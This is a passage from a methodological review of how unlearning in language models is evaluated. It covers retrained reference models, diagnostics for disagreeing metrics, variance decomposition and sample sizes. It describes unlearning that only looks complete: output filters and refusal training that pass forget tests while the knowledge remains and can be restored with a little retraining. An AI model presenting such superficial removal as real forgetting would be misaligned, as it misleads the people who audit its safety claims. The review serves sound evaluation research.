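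A more direct test would need unlearned models whose remaining knowledge is known. Deeb and Roger made such models by freezing the layers that held the facts and running unlearning on the rest. A faithful metric should still detect knowledge in them. Meta-evaluations could add a pool of models like these, along with retrained references that had gone through the same unlearning procedure.

### The case for the retrained reference

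All three meta-evaluations use a retrained reference to judge relearning, and UDS needs one to define its scale. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is the right standard because unlearning is a claim about what the model would have been without the forget set. A retrained model is a direct example of such a model.

Without a comparison to a retrained reference model, the most damaging methods can rank first. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by forgetting, general performance and privacy, measuring privacy by similarity to the reference under membership attacks. Gradient difference came last with a score of 0.009, but first with 0.87 when they left privacy out. Its forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained reference, so it went far beyond what retraining would have done.

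Critics of the standard point out that a retrained model may invent plausible answers when it lacks the facts, which a deployer may not want. It may also still know a "forgotten" fact because the retained data states or implies it. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but don't consider either a failure of unlearning. If the developer may keep data that implies a fact, a correctly unlearned model should be able to infer that fact.

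This reply works for a request to delete particular records, but it is less useful to someone whose address appears in both the forget set and a retained document that nobody noticed. An unlearned model could match the reference and still reveal the address.

### The case against it

**It is not unique.** A single retrained model is only one of many that the same recipe could produce. One strict definition that Yoon and colleagues describe, borrowed from differential privacy, covers all of them. For every set S of possible models, it requires

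P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0, and 20% of retrained models answer a certain question correctly. Then between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models may do so. A single reference can't reveal that 20%.

Chen and colleagues report the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's truth-ratio distribution and that of a matched reference. A model trained only on the retain set should be close to the reference, but for unclear reasons its distance is 0.337, compared with 0.281 for the model trained on everything. The distances for the ten unlearning methods run from 0.130 to 0.324. If the 0.337 reflects ordinary variation between retrained models, all ten methods fall within that variation, and ranking them by this metric would mean little.

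**Full retraining often takes too much compute.** Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be well defined even if it is hard to test. When full retraining is impossible, they suggest repeating only the fine-tuning stage, retraining a smaller model, or using the last checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. Each substitute needs its own justification. For instance, the earlier checkpoint also lacks what the model later learned from the retain set.

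Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that weights alone can't prove that unlearning took place, because different datasets can produce the same model. In a toy example where the model is just the average of its training data, training on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, and so does retraining on 1 and 3. The original model already matches the retrained one exactly, so a developer could claim to have deleted the 2 from the training data without doing anything.

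Neural networks learn from many small updates, and other examples can sometimes produce nearly the same update as an example that a developer is supposed to delete. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that even a record of the whole training process can't formally prove that certain data played no part. They argue that a developer can make auditable claims only about the algorithm it ran.

This is a serious problem for a regulator who has to check a company's claim from the finished model. It matters much less for the experiments in this literature, where the researchers trained each model themselves and know what data they used. Distance from a reference can still show that a method changed a model in the wrong way, even though a distance of zero wouldn't prove deletion.

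### Matching outputs, and filtering the data instead

A model can also match a reference model's outputs without becoming like it in other respects. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never learned it, which should be an ideal form of unlearning. The model imitated the reference well, but a little further training quickly restored the unwanted ability.

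They then trained a new, randomly initialised model on the same kind of outputs. This model behaved like the reference but was much harder to retrain, because it had never contained the unwanted knowledge. Output divergence could therefore be low for both models even though only one lacked the ability. The pair is also useful for meta-evaluations because the models have similar outputs but different training histories. The drawback is that training a new model this way takes a large share of the computation needed for retraining.

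The most direct way to get a model that lacks particular knowledge from pretraining is to filter the data before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models protected by existing methods after pretraining.

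Pairs of filtered and unfiltered models could provide the missing reference for benchmarks such as WMDP, at least at this size. They would be an imperfect standard, because a filter lets some relevant text through and removes some harmless text. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, so a test that puts hints in the prompt could make a model appear to know material it had never learned.

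## Which tests would settle a given disagreement?

Two metrics can both do well in a meta-evaluation and still disagree about a particular set of unlearned models. To find out why, a researcher has to test the possible explanations in the right order, because some results mean little until an earlier check has succeeded. For example, a recovery test that uses a broken scorer will also give misleading results.

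### The procedure

1. **Measure the memorisation gap.** Remove questions that appear in both the forget set and the retain set, then compare the original model's forget accuracy with the retrained reference's. A clear gap rules out the possibility that the model had nothing to forget. A small gap is ambiguous, because a lenient scorer can hide real memorisation, so the researcher should test the scorer before dropping the dataset.
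2. **Test the scorer.** Try it on right answers, wrong answers and a placebo, which treats a wrong letter as the correct one. Include the odd replies that unlearned models write, such as lists of several letters. If the scorer handles all of these and the disagreement remains, scoring is probably not the cause.
3. **Learn each metric's normal spread.** Run every metric on the original model and on several references trained with different seeds. A metric that can't separate the original model from the references can't rank the unlearned models that lie between them.
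4. **Vary the update strength.** Run each method at several strengths and compare methods at equal retain accuracy. If the disagreement appears at every level, a badly chosen learning rate can't explain it.
5. **Change the form of the questions.** Reword them, reorder the options, use new pictures and ask for free-text answers. A disagreement that survives all this isn't peculiar to one format.
6. **Run recovery tests on the unlearned models and the references alike.** Any retraining should use facts unrelated to the ones tested. Only recovery beyond the references' counts towards incomplete forgetting.

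The third step needs more than the single reference that Khan and colleagues trained in each setting. Suppose that five references have forget accuracies of 0.77, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83 (invented values). Their mean is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.022. If such accuracies follow a bell curve, a sixth reference should fall in this range 95% of the time:

0.80 ± 2.78 × 0.022 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.80 ± 0.07

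The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. Unlearned models with accuracies of 0.76 and 0.85 both fall inside the range. A researcher who had trained only one reference would prefer the 0.76 model if that reference scored 0.77, and the 0.85 model if it scored 0.83.

A model can fall inside the range and still differ from the references. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines a null test on two samples of the same model with equivalence tests, for which researchers decide in advance how large a difference they will ignore. Suppose they choose 0.05. A measured gap of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04 has a 90% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the true gap may exceed 0.05. With a standard error of 0.01, the whole interval lies within the limit, so they can claim a match.

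### Mild changes to the questions

A simple change to the prompt can be enough for the fifth step. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines a TOFU question about a forget-set author with one about a retain-set author in a single prompt. In its example, a retrained model got the forget-set question wrong and the retain-set question right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise prompts about the forget set, failed to recognise this one, and the model answered both questions correctly.

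Across the benchmark, both methods did well on retain questions asked alone and much worse on the same questions in pairs. Gradient ascent was more stable, although its score was lower to begin with.

Retain accuracy can also be misleading, because a model can score well on standard retain questions but fail on slightly different ones. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's unlearning data. This generally raised the ordinary model's accuracy, but after RMU, accuracy across MMLU dropped by 28%.

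They also built a filter that replaces a reply with a refusal if the question or reply contains the name of a forget-set author. It blocked at least 99.7% of TOFU's forget questions and left every retain answer intact. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model's activation distance from a reference would be the same as before. Forget accuracy would therefore indicate nearly complete forgetting even though activation distance would show no progress.

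No further experiment can settle that conflict, because the answer depends on the goal. Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers state a *threat model*, a description of what questions an attacker can ask and whether the attacker has the weights. The filter may be adequate if users can only send prompts, but it is useless if they can download the model.

### From pattern to conclusion

| Result | Most likely explanation | What to check before accepting it |
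|---|---|---|
| The disagreement vanishes with a corrected scorer | Scoring artefact | Whether the new scorer passes the placebo test |
| The original model and the references score alike | The test can't show forgetting | Whether the scorer is hiding a gap |
| The methods differ by less than the references do | Ordinary variation between training runs | Whether there are enough references |
| The order changes with the learning rate, but not at equal retain accuracy | Unequal update strength | Whether harder retain questions give the same result |
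| The disagreement appears only among collapsed models | General damage | Whether the healthy models vary enough to show it |
| The references show the same disagreement | Not a residue of the forget set | Whether the retain set contains the same facts |
| Signs of knowledge persist across question forms and exceed the references' | Incomplete forgetting | Whether the excess recurs in new training runs |
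| The same two metrics conflict in the same way on every dataset | Different targets or sensitivities | Whether the datasets share a scorer or coding error |

One disagreement may match several rows, so the researcher should measure it again after each correction.

### A crossed design

A researcher can estimate how much each cause contributes with a *crossed design*, which applies every method to every dataset, scores every unlearned model with every metric, and repeats everything with new seeds. Each seed should produce a new original model, since Lanyon and colleagues found that extra unlearning runs usually can't make up for too few original models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* reports that the outcome of unlearning also depends on the path a model took through training, and that this holds across learning rates.

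The metrics also need a common scale. One choice is progress towards the reference:

progress = 1 − (unlearned model's distance from the reference ÷ original model's distance)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than doing nothing, and a negative score is worse. For forget accuracy, the distance is the absolute gap between the two accuracies.

Here is an invented example with two methods, A and B. Each cell gives A's progress minus B's:

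| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Activation distance | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Method A leads by 0.2 on average. Its lead is 0.6 higher than this on forget accuracy and 0.6 lower on activation distance, and this variation across metrics is the *method-by-metric interaction*. A's average lead is the same on both datasets, so there is no method-by-dataset interaction. These effects predict that A will lead by 0.8 on forget accuracy in each dataset, and the actual leads differ from this by 0.1. That difference is either a three-way interaction or noise, and a single run can't show which.

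Suppose instead that the metrics disagreed only on dataset 1, with leads of +1.0 and −0.6, and both gave +0.2 on dataset 2. The leftover would be 0.4, as large as the method-by-metric effect. A large leftover that recurs across runs therefore suggests a problem with one dataset.

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational tests, extends this to many methods, datasets and runs. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes it as a way to split measurement error into components such as raters, test items and occasions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to benchmarks that use language models as judges, and treated the system under test as the thing to measure. In unlearning, the thing to measure would be the unlearning method.

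A metric or dataset that raises every method's score equally can't change their order, so only components that involve the method matter. These variances are invented:

| Component | Variance | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.20 | Some methods get closer to the reference on every metric |
| Method × metric | 0.30 | Different targets or sensitivities, or an error common to all datasets |
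| Method × dataset | 0.10 | Some methods suit one kind of material better |
| Method × metric × dataset | 0.15 | A dataset that the model never learned, a scorer that fails on one format, or unrepresentative questions |
| Method × run | 0.10 | Lucky or unlucky training runs |
| Remainder | 0.15 | Chance that affects one metric in one run, such as sampled replies |

Only the components that involve both method and metric can make metrics disagree about the methods. They add up to 0.60, of which half recurs everywhere, a quarter belongs to particular datasets and a quarter is chance. If the researcher averages over four datasets with five runs each, the total falls to

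0.30 + 0.15 ÷ 4 + 0.15 ÷ 20 = 0.35

More datasets and runs can never reduce it below 0.30.

Anand found the same kind of limit with judges. The reliability of a score is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.60 however many questions it scored. The limit was about 0.80 if the panel included only current models. In the invented unlearning experiment, the limit for a single metric is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40.

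Such low figures are plausible. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the texts.

The decomposition has to come after the scorer checks, because a bad scorer used on every dataset adds to the method-by-metric component and so looks like a difference in targets. The estimates will also be rough. Anand tested 42 systems, and the uncertainty in the variance between them was still larger than the estimate. An experiment with six unlearning methods would give even less precise estimates.

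The repeated runs also have to be able to produce different results. In Anand's experiment, the service connecting to the judges initially returned saved responses for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which made the noise look like zero. Rerunning a deterministic unlearning method on one original model would have the same effect.

### How many questions are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Suppose their true forget accuracies are 0.80 and 0.83, and the researcher wants 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% significance test. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, both variances count. Using 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each gives

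n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,800 questions per model

With the second model's own variance, 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, the number is about 2,600.

A *paired* test needs fewer because both models answer the same questions and the researcher compares their answers one by one. Questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise to the comparison. For right-or-wrong answers, the variance becomes

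share of questions that only one model gets right − 0.03²

If exactly one of the two models is right on 9% of the questions, about 780 questions are enough. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, across many benchmarks, the paired variance is usually close to the variance of a single model, which is 0.16 here. A paired variance of 0.16 would require about 1,400 questions. Two unlearned copies of the same original model may agree more often than typical pairs do, which would reduce the number needed.

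With 100 forget questions, as in the rebuilt Khan study, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 0.16 for an unpaired comparison, or 0.11 for a paired one by Wang's rule. Many published rankings probably depend on smaller gaps. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

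Ten rewordings of one question give less evidence than ten separate questions, because a model that knows the fact will tend to get them all right. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for this correlation between answers made the standard error three times as large.

All this assumes that the forget questions are a sample from a larger population. Wang notes that if researchers care only about a specific set of questions, they can ignore the sampling error from choosing those questions. If a person asks a company to delete 100 particular records and the company tests them all, a three-point gap is an exact result for that model and those tests, but it is weak evidence about which method would do better on the next request.

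### Two sets of recommendations

Khan and colleagues recommend a similar protocol, in which researchers verify memorisation, remove duplicates, audit the scorer, test several update strengths and compare each unlearned model with both the reference and the original model. The statistical tests should also allow for the similarity between seeds and settings. The protocol requires only one reference and leaves out recovery tests, although Khan and colleagues ran a recovery test in their own experiments.

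Thaker and colleagues focus on benchmark design. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% relied on separate forget and retain questions. They recommend a clearly specified forget set and several question formats, including some that developers haven't seen. They also suggest using fine-tuned material, for which retraining is possible. These measures would make it harder to design a method around the test, but they would not reveal that a scorer is faulty or that the model never learned a fact in the first place.

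Thaker and colleagues also recommend membership inference as a measure of retained data. Khan and colleagues got poor results with one simple attack, but those results don't refute the recommendation. A fairer test would use a per-example attack and also run it on several reference models.

### Composite scores

Faced with conflicting metrics, researchers often average them. Suppose that method A scores 0.9 for forgetting and 0.1 for privacy, and method B scores 0.5 for both:

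| Rule for combining the scores | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% forgetting, 30% privacy | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 30% forgetting, 70% privacy | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The equal-weight average hides A's near-failure on privacy, which taking the lowest score would reveal. Khan and colleagues report that the certification metric ULTRA uses this kind of worst-case rule. But the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If five metrics all have a true value of 0.80 and independent standard errors of 0.05, their lowest measured value will average about 0.74.

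The choice of scale can also decide which method ranks first. Activation distance has no natural maximum, so a researcher might give the method with the smallest distance a score of 1 and the one with the largest a 0. Suppose method A has a distance of 10 and method B has 20, and their scores on a second metric are 0.4 and 0.6. A's average is then 0.70 and B's is 0.30. If the researcher adds a third method with a distance of 110, B's distance score rises from 0 to 0.9 and its average to 0.75, which puts B ahead of A even though neither model has changed.

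Under generalisability theory, averaging five metrics in the invented experiment above would raise the highest possible reliability from 0.40 to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.30 ÷ 5) = 0.77. This calculation treats the metrics as interchangeable measures of one property. If they have different targets, their average is a stable measure of a mixture that may not be useful to anyone.

A developer who can deploy only one model still has to weigh forgetting against privacy and retained knowledge. The developer should choose the weights before seeing the results, based on the harm each failure would do, and report every component and how far the weights can change before another method wins. In the example, A wins whenever forgetting has more than half the weight. Declared weights help when the metrics measure different things, but a faulty metric should be fixed or dropped.

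Even D, the operating-point distance, is a composite that weights its components equally. When Khan and colleagues put all the weight on forget accuracy instead, the correlation between forget accuracy and D for BakLLaVA on MMBench weakened from −0.50 to −0.32.

### When nobody can train a reference

For knowledge from pretraining, a researcher can still test the scorer, vary the update strength, change the form of the questions and compare each unlearned model with the original, but doesn't know the target, which is the score a model without that knowledge would get. On a four-option test, the 25% expected from guessing is a poor substitute, since such a model may still rule out some options by common sense.

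Recovery tests are also harder to interpret without a reference, so it is more important to limit the information that a test adds, as Feng and colleagues recommend. One possible control is a set of questions that are as easy to guess as the forget questions but concern events after the model's training data ended. Suppose that brief retraining raises accuracy by 30 points on the forget questions and by 10 on the recent events. The model couldn't have known about those events, so about 10 points of the rise on the forget questions probably come from the retraining itself.

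Feng and colleagues also recommend memorisation detectors such as the *adversarial compression ratio*:

ratio = tokens in the target text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model write it

If a five-token prompt makes the model write a 20-token passage exactly, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 4. A prompt that short can't contain much of the passage, so the model probably supplied most of it. Feng and colleagues treat a high ratio after unlearning as strong evidence that the information is still in the model. They consider a low ratio inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without having memorised the sentence. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice answers, since a single letter can't be longer than the prompt.

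Researchers can also calibrate each metric on invented facts. To do this, they would fine-tune the model on the facts, include them in the forget set and train reference models for this part of the experiment. Success in removing the invented facts would not show that the method had removed those learned in pretraining.
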